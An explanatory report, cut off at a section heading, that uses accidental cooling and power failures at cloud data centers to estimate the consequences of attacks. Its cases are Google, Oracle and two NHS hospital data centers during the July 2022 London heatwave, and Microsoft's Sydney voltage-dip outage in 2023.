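# Accidental cooling and power failures at cloud data centers as evidence of attack consequences

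## Power, cooling and what an accident can show about an attack

A cloud data center is a building full of servers that its operator rents out over the internet. Banks, hospitals, shops and government offices run their software on them. The servers need constant electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the building also needs cooling that never stops for long. If someone deliberately cut the power or the cooling, how long would the data center be down, and what would its customers and owner lose?

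Attacks themselves provide little evidence. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime before. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, likewise describes the strikes as believed to be the first air attacks aimed at data centers. Earlier attackers targeted the data. In 2024, for example, Ukrainian hackers destroyed the data stored at a data center linked to the Russian military.

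Accidents are far more common than attacks. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a report from the Uptime Institute, which certifies and surveys data centers, found that half of the operators in a 2025 survey had suffered an impactful outage within three years. On-site power failures caused 45% of the most recent ones. Some operators also publish nearly minute-by-minute accounts of what happened, as Google did after the record heat of July 2022. DatacenterDynamics reported outages during that heat at Google, Oracle and a London hospital trust. However, public reports are a skewed sample. Donnellan and colleagues warn that their own public database is skewed toward large, consumer-facing services, which press reports favor, and omits failures that no outsider notices.

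### From the grid to the servers

Power arrives from the utility, often over more than one feed, and passes through transformers and switchgear to the UPS (uninterruptible power supply), which uses batteries or a spinning mass to carry the load for seconds or minutes. Distribution units then deliver it to the racks that hold the servers. When the grid fails, the UPS keeps the servers running without interruption while the generators start, and a transfer switch moves the building onto generator power. A grid failure alone should therefore not stop a well-built data center. Outages tend to come from failures in the backup equipment. UPS failures were the most common cause of major power outages that operators reported to Donnellan and colleagues, followed by failures of transfer switches and generators.

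Cooling equipment usually has less backup power than the servers. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder note in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, that fans, pumps and chillers typically have no UPS and sometimes no generator either. AWS's *Infrastructure layer* page describes a similar arrangement, with UPS units for "certain functions" and generators for the whole facility. So for a while after a power failure, the servers keep running on batteries and producing heat while the cooling is off.

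Heat normally leaves the servers in stages. Fans inside them draw in cool air at the front and blow it out hot at the back. Air handlers, which are large cabinets with fans and coils, blow the hot air over coils of cold water and return it cool to the hall. The chilled-water loop (pipes, pumps, valves and tanks) carries the warmed water to chillers, which cool it again and release the heat to the outside air through cooling towers or dry coolers. Every stage has to work. If the pumps stop, the building has only the cold already stored in its coils and pipes, even if the chillers still work.

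Chillers are also slow to restart after a power failure. Their controls typically tolerate a power loss of less than a quarter of a cycle, which is 5 milliseconds on a 50 Hz grid. After a longer loss, the chiller checks its compressor, oil and water before it starts again. Lin and colleagues put the whole restart at 10 to 15 minutes, or 4 to 5 for faster designs. A voltage dip (a brief fall in supply voltage, also called a sag) can therefore leave a building without cooling for 15 minutes, even if the power returns at once. The interruption can last longer if the returning water is so hot by the time the chiller is ready that pressure in the evaporator trips it again within minutes, as Wild (2026) explains in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*.

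### Spare machines, spare buildings

Engineers guard against single failures with redundancy, or spare capacity. If a hall needs N chillers, N+1 means one spare, N+2 means two spares, and 2N means two complete systems, either of which can carry the load alone. Suppose a hall needs one chiller and has two, each out of action 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, both are out at once 0.01% of the time, or a little under an hour a year.

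Spare units provide the expected protection only if they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several units together. For example, two chillers may stand on the same hot roof or respond to the same faulty signal. Control equipment often connects machines that are otherwise separate. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates breakers, pumps or generators, may control a whole row of spares. Adding another chiller under the same controller does not protect against a fault in that controller.

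Cloud providers apply the same idea to whole buildings. A region is a provider's group of data centers in one area, and a zone is a part of it meant to fail independently of the others. AWS's *Availability Zones* page describes a zone as one or more data centers with their own power and networking, up to 60 miles (about 100 km) from the region's other zones, so that a flood, fire or utility failure should not reach two at once. AWS also applies N+1 to its core applications, keeping enough spare capacity for the remaining sites to take over if one data center fails. Losing a building therefore doesn't always interrupt a customer's service. A customer with copies running in two zones may hardly notice the loss, but one with everything in the affected zone goes offline.

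### Protective shutdown and the time available

Overheating servers are usually switched off before heat damages them, which is called a protective shutdown. The usual guideline, which *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) takes from the engineering society ASHRAE, is to keep the air entering servers below 27°C, though ASHRAE allows 32°C for many servers. The same paper notes that an older AI chip, Nvidia's V100, starts to slow itself at about 85°C. Servers usually turn off when the processor exceeds 95°C, according to *Runtime data center temperature prediction using Grammatical Evolution techniques* (2022), but engineers may switch them off by hand much earlier. Google Cloud's engineers cut the power at a London data center "to prevent an even longer outage or damage to machines", according to the company's *Service Health* (2022) report. An outage after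 a cooling failure is therefore often the operator's choice, and doesn't in itself show that heat destroyed anything.

How long do operators have to choose? A rough answer for an air-cooled hall needs only one division:

warming rate = heat load ÷ heat capacity of the air and equipment

Lin and colleagues describe an example hall 30 m long, 24 m wide and 4 m high, with 100 racks that draw 4 kW each, or 400 kW in all. This estimate of how fast it would warm assumes that all cooling stops at once, the servers keep drawing full power, the air mixes perfectly, and the walls, floor and cold water absorb no heat. It also assumes that the hall starts at a uniform 20°C and that any equipment included in the calculation warms at the same rate as the air. The hall holds 2,880 cubic meters of air. At 1.2 kg per cubic meter and 1.005 kJ per kilogram per degree, that air absorbs about 3,470 kJ for each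 degree it warms. The racks release 400 kJ of heat every second, so if only the air absorbed it, the hall would warm by 0.115°C a second, or 6.9°C a minute.

The equipment slows the warming by an amount that depends on how much of it absorbs heat. Ibrahim (2013) measured the heat capacity of one ordinary server at 11.1 kJ per degree. If every server draws 350 W, the top of the range in those tests, the hall has about 1,140 servers, which together add about 12,700 kJ per degree. Counting the full mass of each rack gives a larger figure. Each rack weighs 545 kg, and Ibrahim's range for the main materials in a server is 0.5 to 0.9 kJ per kilogram per degree.

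| What absorbs the heat | Heat capacity (kJ per °C) | Warming per minute | Time from 20°C to 32°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air only | 3,470 | 6.9°C | 1.7 minutes |
| Air and servers | 16,200 | 1.5°C | 8 minutes |
| Air and whole racks, at 0.5 kJ/kg·°C | 30,700 | 0.8°C | 15 minutes |
| Air and whole racks, at 0.9 kJ/kg·°C | 52,500 | 0.5°C | 26 minutes |

The top row is the most accurate at first, because servers take several minutes to absorb or release heat (Erden, Ezzat Khalifa and Schmidt, 2013, *Room-level transient CFD modeling of rack shutdown*). After that, the lower rows are more accurate. Lin and colleagues find about the same initial rate of warming and write that the rise can easily reach 5°C a minute or more. They also simulated a power cut in this hall in which the generators start after one minute and the chillers after twelve. The air peaked at 41°C and stayed above the acceptable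 limit for a quarter of an hour, until about 17 minutes after the cut.

Real halls can heat faster or slower than the simple calculation predicts. Servers can overheat sooner because air mixes unevenly and hot exhaust returns to their inlets. In a second simulation by Lin and colleagues, with the same 400 kW load in a room a tenth the size, every part of the room was too hot after about five minutes, and the "cold" aisles soon became hotter than the "hot" ones. Stored chilled water slows the heating. With fans and pumps on UPS power, a tank holding 4.9 cubic meters would be enough to cool the larger hall during a twelve-minute chiller restart. Tripling the hall's load to 1,200 kW would require more than five times as much water, 26.5 cubic meters.

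In a 2018 experiment at Binghamton University, servers in the same room heated up at different rates after a cooling failure. Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues stopped the cooling unit's fans while 242 servers ran at full load, drawing 88 kW in all, and timed how long the air entering three of the hottest-running servers took to reach 32°C. With the aisle doors shut, the servers' built-in sensors reached 32°C after 11, 24 and 30 minutes. Of the separate sensors at the same servers' inlets, however, one took 44 minutes and the other two had still not reached 32°C when the researchers restarted the fans. The failure was also mild, because the servers could still pull air through the cold coils and from the space under the floor.

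None of this applies to the densest AI halls. A current Nvidia rack with 72 AI chips draws more than 120 kW, and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts the practical ceiling for air cooling at roughly 35 kW a rack. Such racks need liquid cooling, which moves far more heat but has less material to store it. Wild, an engineer at the consultancy Cundall, modeled a chilled-water system without a storage tank or UPS power for its pumps and fans, and found that temperatures would pass ASHRAE's thresholds within seconds. Cundall sells this kind of modeling, but it checked the model's water temperatures against a live power-loss test, and they agreed to within 0.2°C.

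### Measuring an outage

"How long was it down?" has several correct answers for the same accident, and a comparison between accidents is worthless if it mixes them. Five measures keep them apart:

- Time to shutdown runs from the loss of power or cooling to the moment the servers stop, whether an engineer, an automatic cut-out or an empty battery stops them.
- Plant restoration time runs from the loss of power or cooling until that power or cooling works again.
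- Service restoration time runs from the loss of service until most customers' services work again.
- The recovery tail is the further time that engineers need to repair the last few machines, disks or databases.
- Permanent loss covers equipment that the operator has to replace and data that nobody can recover.

Operators measure the length of an outage from different starting points. For its London outage, Google Cloud published separate durations for the cooling, the services and the last machines, but counted all three from when its engineers switched the servers off, about three and a half hours after the first alert. Services also tend to recover well after the power and cooling equipment does. Donnellan and colleagues observe that even a brief loss of power can lead to a long recovery while systems restart, copies of data resynchronize and technicians replace broken equipment.

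Recovery takes far longer when equipment is permanently lost. The World Economic Forum (2026) says the time to rebuild depends on construction, the supply of scarce parts and the commissioning of new power and cooling systems. Generators, transformers, switchgear and UPS units are already in short supply worldwide. The Forum also cites construction costs of $9.3 million to $15 million per megawatt of data center capacity in the United States.

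### From an accident to an attack

An accident shows what follows from a given physical failure, but not whether an attack would cause the same failure. If the pumps stop, the hall warms at the same rate whether a software fault or a saboteur stopped them, the servers shut down at the same temperatures, and the databases need the same checks afterwards. This holds only if the physical failure is the same. A tripped pump and a wrecked pump both deliver no water, but an engineer can restart the tripped pump in minutes and has to order a replacement for the wrecked one. An accident in which a pump tripped would therefore indicate how soon the servers would shut down if an attacker wrecked it, but not how long the plant would take to restore.

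The other step is to determine whether an attacker could cause that failure at all, or cause it again after the operator has repaired the fault. The accident provides no evidence about either. It may have required both a rare heatwave and a hidden defect, a combination no attacker can arrange.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For an intentional hazard, vulnerability commonly means the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds, according to a US government definition reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)* entry. Accidents provide evidence about consequence but almost none about threat or vulnerability.

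For floods and earthquakes, analysts can estimate the three terms and multiply them. The National Research Council rejects that calculation for terrorism because the terms depend on one another. An attacker can use public outage reports to choose the failure with the longest recovery, and an operator can use the same reports to prevent that failure. So the average accident need not resemble the average attack, and it is debatable whether accidents on balance understate or overstate the harm from attacks.

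## London, July 2022: cooling failures in a record heatwave

On Tuesday 19 July 2022 the temperature in England reached 40.3°C, the highest on record in the United Kingdom. That afternoon, cooling failed or faltered in at least four London data centers: one of Google's, one of Oracle's, and the two that Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust ran for its hospitals. Google and Oracle had most customers' services working again by the next morning, while the hospitals needed about six weeks. The weather was much the same at all four sites, so most of the difference in recovery time must come from the equipment and what people did.

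Mai Barakat, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, told Tech Monitor that most operators withstood the heat by preparing in the week before. Some sprayed their rooftop cooling units with hoses, according to IT Brew's *Google and Oracle's London data centers fry in heat wave* (2022). Because the four failures were exceptions, they are better evidence of what happens after cooling stops than of how often heat stops it.

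### Google: three and a half hours to shutdown

The most detailed account of the cloud failures is Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), an incident report completed ten days after the failures. The report uses US Pacific time, eight hours behind London, but times here are converted to London time. The sequence begins at 14:33, when engineers received an alert about two cooling systems in a building that housed part of one of the London region's three zones.

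Engineers started work on the problem at 15:02. At 16:06 they stopped 42% of the region's preemptible virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, and Google rents out preemptible ones cheaply on the condition that it can stop them at any time. Stopping them reduced the heat in the building where cooling was failing and made room in the other two zones for customers who had to move. This wasn't enough, so at 18:05 the engineers decided to switch off the building. Within two minutes, all of its virtual machines, about 35% of those in the zone, had stopped.

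Three and a half hours is much longer than the minutes a hall with no cooling takes to overheat, probably because this building still had some cooling. In a preliminary report on 21 July, Google described a partial failure and blamed two separate chiller breakdowns combined with the heat. The final report refers only to a "simultaneous failure of multiple, redundant cooling systems", and DatacenterDynamics noted that Google did not disclose what had gone wrong with them. Google also published no indoor temperatures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the heat stopped both chillers, which would make this a common-cause failure, or whether each chiller had its own fault that the heat exposed.

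The two versions also give different times. According to the preliminary version, the cooling weakened at 12:30, two hours before the alert, and engineers powered off servers at 17:04. Some entries in the final report fit these earlier times better. BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, had errors from 12:40, and 38% of the zone's disk volumes became unavailable at 17:13, almost an hour before the official shutdown. Engineers may have switched off some storage first and everything else at 18:05. Depending on which times are right, the building ran on weakened cooling for between three and a half and five and a half hours.

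### Why one building's failure reached the whole region

Only one building overheated, but customers had trouble across the region, even with services that Google designs to survive the loss of a zone. The company found two main causes.

One was a mistake by its own engineers, who meant to steer internal traffic away from the failing zone but steered it away from all three. The other two zones held intact copies of customers' data, but the storage services couldn't reach any copy of some files. The engineers corrected the routing at 20:35, six hours after the first alert.

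The start times suggest that this mistake did more harm across the region than the heat did. Dataflow, which processes streams of data, began to stall at 15:11. Live updates from the Firestore database stopped at 15:15, Cloud Storage began to fail at 15:18, and API Gateway, which passes requests between programs, followed at 15:20. All four problems began within nine minutes, soon after the engineers had started work and almost three hours before they shut the building. Google says the routing change came at the start of the incident but doesn't give the exact minute, so the comparison with the heat is an inference.

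The other cause was an outdated rule, used only in London, for placing copies of data. Cloud Storage keeps each file in at least two clusters of machines, which should not depend on the same data center, but the rule had let three of the region's clusters depend on the building that failed. In a few cases, both copies of a file were in clusters that went offline. Between 15:18 and 16:54, about 14% of attempts to read files in the region failed, which affected 24% of customer projects there. Customers could still save new files.

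Google wrote that customers regained access to their files as soon as engineers corrected the routing, at 20:35. But in its entry for Cloud Storage, the company listed reads as recovering at 16:54, before the building had shut down. This discrepancy makes it hard to tell how much of the damage each cause did.

Other safeguards failed in smaller ways. Some customers had paid for databases with a standby copy in a second zone, but 31% of such databases with their main copy in the affected zone could not switch over. About 8% of the region's two-zone disks did not detect the fault, and staff had to force them to run on one copy, finishing at 19:50. Secret Manager, which stores passwords and keys for other programs, ran its London service from the failed building. Secrets that customers kept only in London were therefore unavailable for 77 minutes, and some programs in other buildings could not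 start without them.

None of these faults depended on why the cooling had failed, so an attack that stopped the same chillers that day could also have disrupted the whole region. A later attack might not do so if Google has repaired and re-tested its failover automation, as it promised. The company also promised to audit its cooling equipment worldwide.

### Restarting took longer than the repair

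The cooling was working again at 22:13, 4 hours 8 minutes after the shutdown. Google counts its cloud services as restored at 12:28 the next day, 18 hours 23 minutes after the shutdown, and the last affected machines at 05:20 on 21 July, 35 hours 15 minutes after it.

For a typical customer, the outage lasted closer to ten hours than eighteen. Most virtual machines began to come back at 04:18, and about 96% of the unavailable disk volumes had recovered without help by 04:30. Customers waited four hours for cooling to be restored and another six for the restart, because engineers first had to bring up the services that Google's virtual machines depend on in a careful order.

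Some recovery work continued after the incident formally ended. Google's records of what should be running contradicted one another for about 0.6% of the zone's virtual machines, or about twenty of the 3,509 counted in the report. Staff had to reconcile the records by hand and finished at 10:32 on 21 July, five hours after the formal end and 40 hours after the shutdown. A backlog of requests to create and delete data-processing clusters lasted until 00:45 on 22 July.

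Google reported no ruined servers. Some services lost temporary data held in memory, which they could rebuild. Google's customers mostly lost business. Teemill, which prints clothing to order, told Tech Monitor that tens of thousands of businesses it supported couldn't make sales. SiteGround, which hosts websites on Google's machines, found that many of its servers would not start after the cooling returned, and began rebuilding from backups in Amsterdam. It was running again at 12:42 on 20 July, within 15 minutes of the time Google gives for full service.

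### Oracle: a similar failure with a thinner record

Oracle's data center failed in much the same way. Two cooler units broke down when the heat forced them to work beyond their design limits, according to an Oracle notice in ITPro's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues*. Temperatures rose, and some computing equipment went into protective shutdown. In an earlier notice, covered in Computer Weekly's *UK heatwave sparks cooling system meltdown*, Oracle described powering down some infrastructure itself to prevent uncontrolled hardware failures. Some servers may therefore have shut down automatically while engineers switched off others. The affected services included computing, storage and networking, according to SiliconANGLE (2022).

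The repair took longer than Oracle had hoped. PC Gamer's *Google, Oracle datacenters melt down in extreme European heatwave* quotes a notice in which Oracle expected to restore its spare cooling capacity within one or two hours. At 20:00 London time its engineers were still working on the cooling, and temperatures were falling partly because they had switched off "non-critical" systems.

News outlets disagree about how long the outage lasted. Computer Weekly reports that it ran from just after 13:00 until 04:00, and Tech Monitor from 14:10 until 11:00. Part of the disagreement looks like a time-zone error. The status notice in BornCity's *Heat wave brings Google and Oracle cloud to its knees in UK* (2022) gives the start as 13:10 UTC, which was 14:10 in London. By 04:57 London time, Oracle was reporting normal temperatures and working services, except for some customers of one product, Integration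 Cloud. Engineers had manually restarted the virtual machines that did not recover on their own. The later finish of 11:00 presumably marks the end of the Integration Cloud problem. If so, most services were back in under 15 hours and the rest in about 21. Oracle didn't say when its cooling was working again, so readers can't separate repair time from restart time as they can with Google's report.

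### Guy's and St Thomas': the cooler room fared worse

Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital trust rather than a cloud provider, ran two small data centers of its own with help from contractors. They hosted 371 IT systems, including patient records, prescriptions and orders for tests. The trust's *Review of the Guy's and St Thomas' IT Critical Incident* (2023) is unusually frank about what went wrong. The two sites were less than two miles apart, and each acted as the other's backup. This was a sensible precaution against a fire or a burst pipe, but it didn't help against hot weather, which reached both sites at once.

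The air conditioners at Guy's dated from 2006. The trust's maintenance contractor said they were designed for outside air of up to 32°C, though they had kept working at 38°C in 2019. In March 2022 staff had applied for £195,000 to replace them, and the application was still under review. On 19 July the first alert came at 11:29, with the room at 26°C. Pressure then built up in the condensers, the outdoor units that release the heat, and from 12:18 it tripped one safety switch after another. The cooling had failed by 12:50. Staff began a controlled shutdown of some equipment at 13:34, but the room still reached 50.3°C at 14:16. The room cooled after an engineer hosed the condensers with cold water, which was delayed by confusion about where to find a water supply. Some network equipment overheated and stopped working, but the data center was running again at 09:15 the next morning.

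The cooling at St Thomas' never failed completely. Hot exhaust air collected around the condensers, a problem that the contractor had reported in 2018 and the trust had only partly fixed. Staff had planned to hose the condensers, but a broken connector delayed them. The room peaked at 36.2°C, within the equipment's 40°C limit. Yet at 14:22 disks began to fail in a shared storage array that held the data for many servers, and they kept failing until 22:00, hours after the room had cooled. The room lost its storage, although the one that had reached 50°C was working by the next morning.

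The trust identified three probable reasons for the failure but couldn't determine how much each had contributed. The array dated from 2015 or 2016 and was near the end of its working life. The humidity had dropped below 20%, which makes damage from static electricity more likely. The third reason was the heat, although another shelf of equipment in the same data center reached 43°C and kept working. NetApp, the manufacturer, pointed to disks past their recommended lifetime and a software fix that may have been missing. NetApp had an interest in blaming age and maintenance, and the trust couldn't confirm the disks' age.

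Age matters so much because the disks at St Thomas' worked in groups of 20 to 22, and each group could survive the loss of only two. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each disk in a group of 22 has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. The chance of losing three or more, and so the whole group, is about 0.13%. If age and heat raise each disk's chance of failing to 10%, the group's chance rises to 38%, almost 300 times as high. At St Thomas', more disks failed while technicians were trying to rebuild the groups.

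### Six weeks on paper

Both rooms returned to normal temperatures by 17:20 the same day, and the trust at first expected to restore its systems within days. But it had lost much of its storage, and replacements took about four weeks to arrive. The software that copied data between the two sites had left some backup servers in a conflicting state when both sites failed together, so staff had to extract the files by hand. The trust's plan for the order in which to restart its systems was stored on the damaged disks. Many of the 371 systems depended on one another in ways nobody had written down, and only a few people understood them well enough to direct the work.

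The emergency department's system began to return on 24 July and electronic prescribing on 29 July. Most functions were back by the end of August, and the trust describes the outage as six weeks without core clinical systems. Some clinical systems and data were still inaccessible when the trust ended its emergency response on 21 September. An unrelated ransomware attack on a supplier on 4 August disrupted two other systems and added to the work, so the heat did not cause all of that month's disruption.

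The failure affected 750 servers and physically damaged 145. Backups from the night before limited the possible data loss to less than 24 hours of changes on eleven servers. The trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. That figure excludes the cost of cancelled work and the replacement storage, worth about £1 million, that NetApp supplied free.

The main effect on patients was delay. During the two weeks when the main patient systems were down, the hospitals carried out 71% of their usual planned surgical admissions and 68% of their usual diagnostic tests. One patient missed a pancreas transplant because staff could not have monitored blood results quickly enough after surgery. The pancreas went unused, but the patient later had a successful transplant. By January 2023 the trust had found 20 cases of minor harm besides the missed transplant, and no deaths or severe harm that it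 attributed to the outage. The count may be low, because staff reported fewer incidents than usual while the systems were down and the review of harm was still open.

### The same heat, different recoveries

| | Google | Oracle | Guy's | St Thomas' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | 14:33 | 14:10 | 11:29 | 12:05 |
| What happened to the cooling | Two chillers failed | Two cooler units failed | Air conditioners tripped repeatedly | Weakened; one compressor tripped |
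| Shutdown | Whole building, 18:05 | Part of the equipment | Part of the equipment, from 13:34 | None reported before disks failed |
| Temperature or cooling back to normal | 22:13 | By 04:57 next day | By 17:20 | By 17:20 |
| Most services back | 04:18 to 12:28 next day | By 04:57 next day | End of August (trust as a whole) | End of August (trust as a whole) |
| Hardware damage | None reported | None reported | Some network equipment overheated | Storage array destroyed |

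Although the hospitals got their rooms back to normal fastest, they took the longest to restore their services. Guy's was without effective cooling for about four and a half hours, while more than seven and a half hours passed between Google's first alert and its repair. The length of a cooling failure therefore does not reliably predict the length of the outage that follows, which depends more on whether anything breaks before the cooling returns. An attack that stopped the cooling for one afternoon could likewise disrupt an operator's services for a day or for several weeks.

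Shutting down early probably saved Google and Oracle from the kind of damage the hospitals suffered. Both companies gave this as their reason for switching equipment off, and neither reported losing any. But nobody knows what would have happened if the servers had stayed on, and most of the equipment at Guy's survived 50°C. The disruption from shutting down is much clearer, since Google took more than a third of a zone's virtual machines offline and most of them stayed off for at least ten hours. At the hospitals, some of the shutdown was involuntary. DatacenterDynamics reported that Beverley Bryant, the trust's chief digital information officer, told staff the servers had "collapsed in an unmanaged and uncoordinated way". At St Thomas', though, a rule to switch off at the equipment's 40°C limit would not have saved the storage, because the room never got that hot.

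Old cooling equipment explains part of the hospitals' trouble. Arup, an engineering firm that the trust hired afterwards, advised that chillers from before 2010 tend to start failing at 35°C and to stop above 40°C, while newer ones should work normally up to 40°C and fail only above 45°C. The units at Guy's fit that pattern, but the trust had upgraded the condensers at St Thomas' to work in outside air of up to 45°C, and the problem there was their location. Large cloud companies were vulnerable too, as Oracle's overstretched coolers showed.

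The hospital trust's greater handicap was that its only live backup was in the same heat. Google lost one building in a region of three zones, and once its engineers had undone their routing mistake, the other two zones could take over much of the work. Even with newer air conditioners at Guy's, the trust would still have had hundreds of interdependent systems to restart whenever something else destroyed the storage at St Thomas'.

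## Sydney 2023 and the Netherlands 2026: voltage dips that stopped the cooling

On the late-winter evening of 30 August 2023, lightning caused a voltage dip that stopped the cooling in two of Microsoft's data halls in Sydney. On 15 July 2026, a three-millisecond dip stopped the cooling in a Dutch data center where another company housed some of Google's equipment. Neither dip destroyed a chiller, but in both places the controls that should have restarted the cooling failed, and people had to restart it by hand.

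### Sydney: thirteen chillers to restart by hand

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, divides its Sydney region, Australia East, into three zones. A thunderstorm over the city that evening produced more than 20,000 lightning strikes in three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft state recent cloud outage recovery was slower then hoped*. One bolt struck electrical equipment 18 miles (29 km) from one of the zones, and at 08:41 UTC (18:41 in Sydney) the voltage on the utility's line dipped. Microsoft's early notices, which the search-software company Elastic passed on to its customers in *Some hosts in Azure Australia East zone 3 are unreachable* (2023), described a voltage surge, but the later reviews describe a sag.

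Microsoft published a preliminary review on 2 September and a final one on 21 September, according to *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023), the outage log of Global-Roam, an energy-software company that relied on Azure. The two reviews differ on whether the site had enough staff and on how long the recovery took. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* describes the preliminary review, and Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels* quotes the final one at length.

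The dip shut down chillers at several data centers on the campus. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, said 20 chillers were in a fault state. Thirteen did not restart automatically, which implies the other seven did. Five of the thirteen cooled the two halls that Microsoft eventually lost.

Those halls shared seven chillers, five running and two on standby. Microsoft described this as N+2 in its preliminary review, but said in its final review that the halls needed only four chillers, so three were spare. After the dip, all five running chillers stopped and only one of the standby units worked, leaving one chiller for a load that needed four.

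The others stayed off because a chiller can't start by itself. It cools water that a pump pushes through it, and without that flow the water inside could freeze. So the controls normally start the pump and check that water is moving before they start the compressor. In Sydney this sequence failed at the first step. According to Microsoft's preliminary review, the pumps "did not get the run signal from the chillers", so both the pumps and the chillers stayed off. Microsoft asked the manufacturer to find out why the signal was missing and later changed the software that manages the chillers. Lightning explains the dip, though Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* raises the question of whether the failure should count as a cyber incident, malicious or not.

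In a fast-restart design from the manufacturer Trane Technologies (2024), a UPS keeps the chiller's controller running while the main power is off. The compressors get their start command 64 seconds after the power returns, without an outside signal, and reach 80% of full load in about three minutes. These are a manufacturer's figures for its own product, but they show how short the gap in cooling can be when the controls work.

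When the automatic restart failed, technicians had to go up to the roofs and reset the chillers one at a time, building by building. By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in the chilled-water loop had become too warm. Taking in water above its limit can damage a chiller, so its built-in protection blocks the restart. The last five therefore wouldn't start, even though they were intact and had power.

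### Why switching off servers restarted the chillers

At 11:34 UTC, almost three hours after the dip, Microsoft's staff began remotely shutting down everything still running in the two halls. Some equipment had already switched itself off because of the heat. The chillers were running again at 12:12, 38 minutes after the shutdown began.

A simple heat balance shows why the shutdown helped:

warming rate of the water = (heat from the halls − heat the chillers remove) ÷ heat capacity of the water

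Microsoft hasn't published the quantities, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the halls release 4 megawatts of heat, each chiller can remove 1 megawatt, and the loop holds 100 cubic meters of water, which absorbs about 419 megajoules for each degree it warms. With one chiller running, 3 megawatts go into the water, and it warms by 0.43°C a minute, or 10°C in 23 minutes. Once the water has passed the limit, resetting a chiller won't work, because the water keeps getting warmer while the technicians try. If the servers stop, the one working chiller can cool the loop by 0.14°C a minute, which is about 5°C in 38 minutes. The real loop would cool more slowly at first, because the air and racks would still be giving up stored heat. The example also assumes that the working chiller shared a loop with the five stopped ones, which isn't clear from Microsoft's account.

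Shutting down the servers in Sydney was therefore part of the repair as well as a way to protect them, because nobody could fix the cooling until they were off. In London, Google's engineers switched off servers to protect them while someone else fixed the cooling. By the same arithmetic, an earlier shutdown in Sydney could have been partial. In the example, switching off three-quarters of the load early would have held the water temperature steady, so that staff could still restart the chillers manually while a quarter of the servers kept working.

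### Were three technicians too few?

In its preliminary review, Microsoft described a night team of three as "insufficient to restart the chillers in a timely manner" on a campus of that size, and it temporarily increased the team to seven. Many headlines repeated the figure of three, which Microsoft corrected in its final review. The three were only the technicians able to reset chillers, and Hughes said other staff were on site and in the operations center.

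In its final review, Microsoft also changed its diagnosis. It said the same team could have prevented the outage by following a "load based" order, starting with the chillers that serve the hottest and busiest halls. The company has since adopted that order.

The chiller counts support this version, though Microsoft had an obvious interest in it, since a poor checklist is less embarrassing than an understaffed site. If the halls needed four chillers and one was already running, the technicians had to restart only three of the five in time, out of thirteen restarts in all. The preliminary review fits this version less well. According to its timeline, as given in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours*, staff had failed to stabilize the five chillers by 11:15 "after multiple chiller restarts", which might mean that the chillers would not have kept running anyway.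 iTnews concluded that a bigger team would only have run into the same problem sooner. The published accounts don't rule out either reading, because they don't say when the technicians reached the five chillers or when the water passed the limit.

Recovery is much easier when only one machine gets stuck, as a case at the web-hosting company Contabo shows. Contabo's *How We Kept It Cool This Time* describes a power outage at 18:52 after which the cooling failed to restart. An alarm sounded at 19:24. A technician started looking at 19:30, found one pump stuck in reset mode at 20:14, and reset it by hand. No customer noticed. Contabo had prepared for this after an earlier failure in the same building, when it had depended on outside help.

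One technician was enough for one pump, and three would probably have been enough for one chiller in Sydney. John Booth, a consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that three is a usual number for a night shift. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute replied that no rule of thumb exists and that each site has to calculate its own needs. This is difficult because a common-cause failure multiplies the work without adding any people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the whole team needs ten minutes for each chiller, including the walk. It would reach a single failed chiller almost at once, but if thirteen failed, the last five would wait at least 80 minutes. If an attacker disabled many machines at once, the repair time for one would therefore be a poor guide to the length of the outage, even if each repair took only a few minutes.

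### Damaged storage and 250,000 databases

The temperature in the halls was back within limits by 13:30 UTC, and all the equipment had power again by 15:10. The machines that run customers' programs then came back online, but storage and databases took much longer to recover.

The failure affected seven storage clusters, and heat had damaged some of their hardware. Because the storage machines were off, technicians couldn't use the normal diagnostic tools. They had to remove and reinsert components one at a time to find the ones that prevented each machine from starting. They replaced several, but had to temporarily reinstall some of the faulty parts to recover all the data. Microsoft's automation made the job harder by approving outdated requests and marking some healthy machines as unhealthy. According to iTnews, some customers lost service completely because every copy of their data was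 on machines that had shut down or broken.

After the storage was back, a cluster that held more than 250,000 databases failed. Some databases were unavailable, some dropped connections now and then, and others worked normally, so Microsoft struggled to work out which customers were still affected. Its engineers tried to move databases out of the failing cluster, but they had no well-tested tools for doing so and had to run a script by hand for every move. This became the biggest obstacle to recovery. Data Center Dynamics reported that about half of the region's clusters for Cosmos DB, another Microsoft database service, also went down or became heavily degraded.

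None of these software problems required heat damage, and a sudden loss of power might have caused some of them too. The damaged storage parts, however, are direct evidence that a few hours without enough cooling can break equipment in a large, modern cloud data center, not only in an old hospital server room.

Customers with standby copies in another region could switch to them. Microsoft did not move everyone else to another region, and Brent Ozar, a database consultant, defends this because those customers had chosen not to pay for a second copy. He criticizes Microsoft for being unable to tell customers which of their databases were down, which left them unsure whether to start their own recovery plans. A reader commented on his article that automatic failover had failed even for customers who paid for it, and that Microsoft admitted this in its final review.

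### How long was Sydney down?

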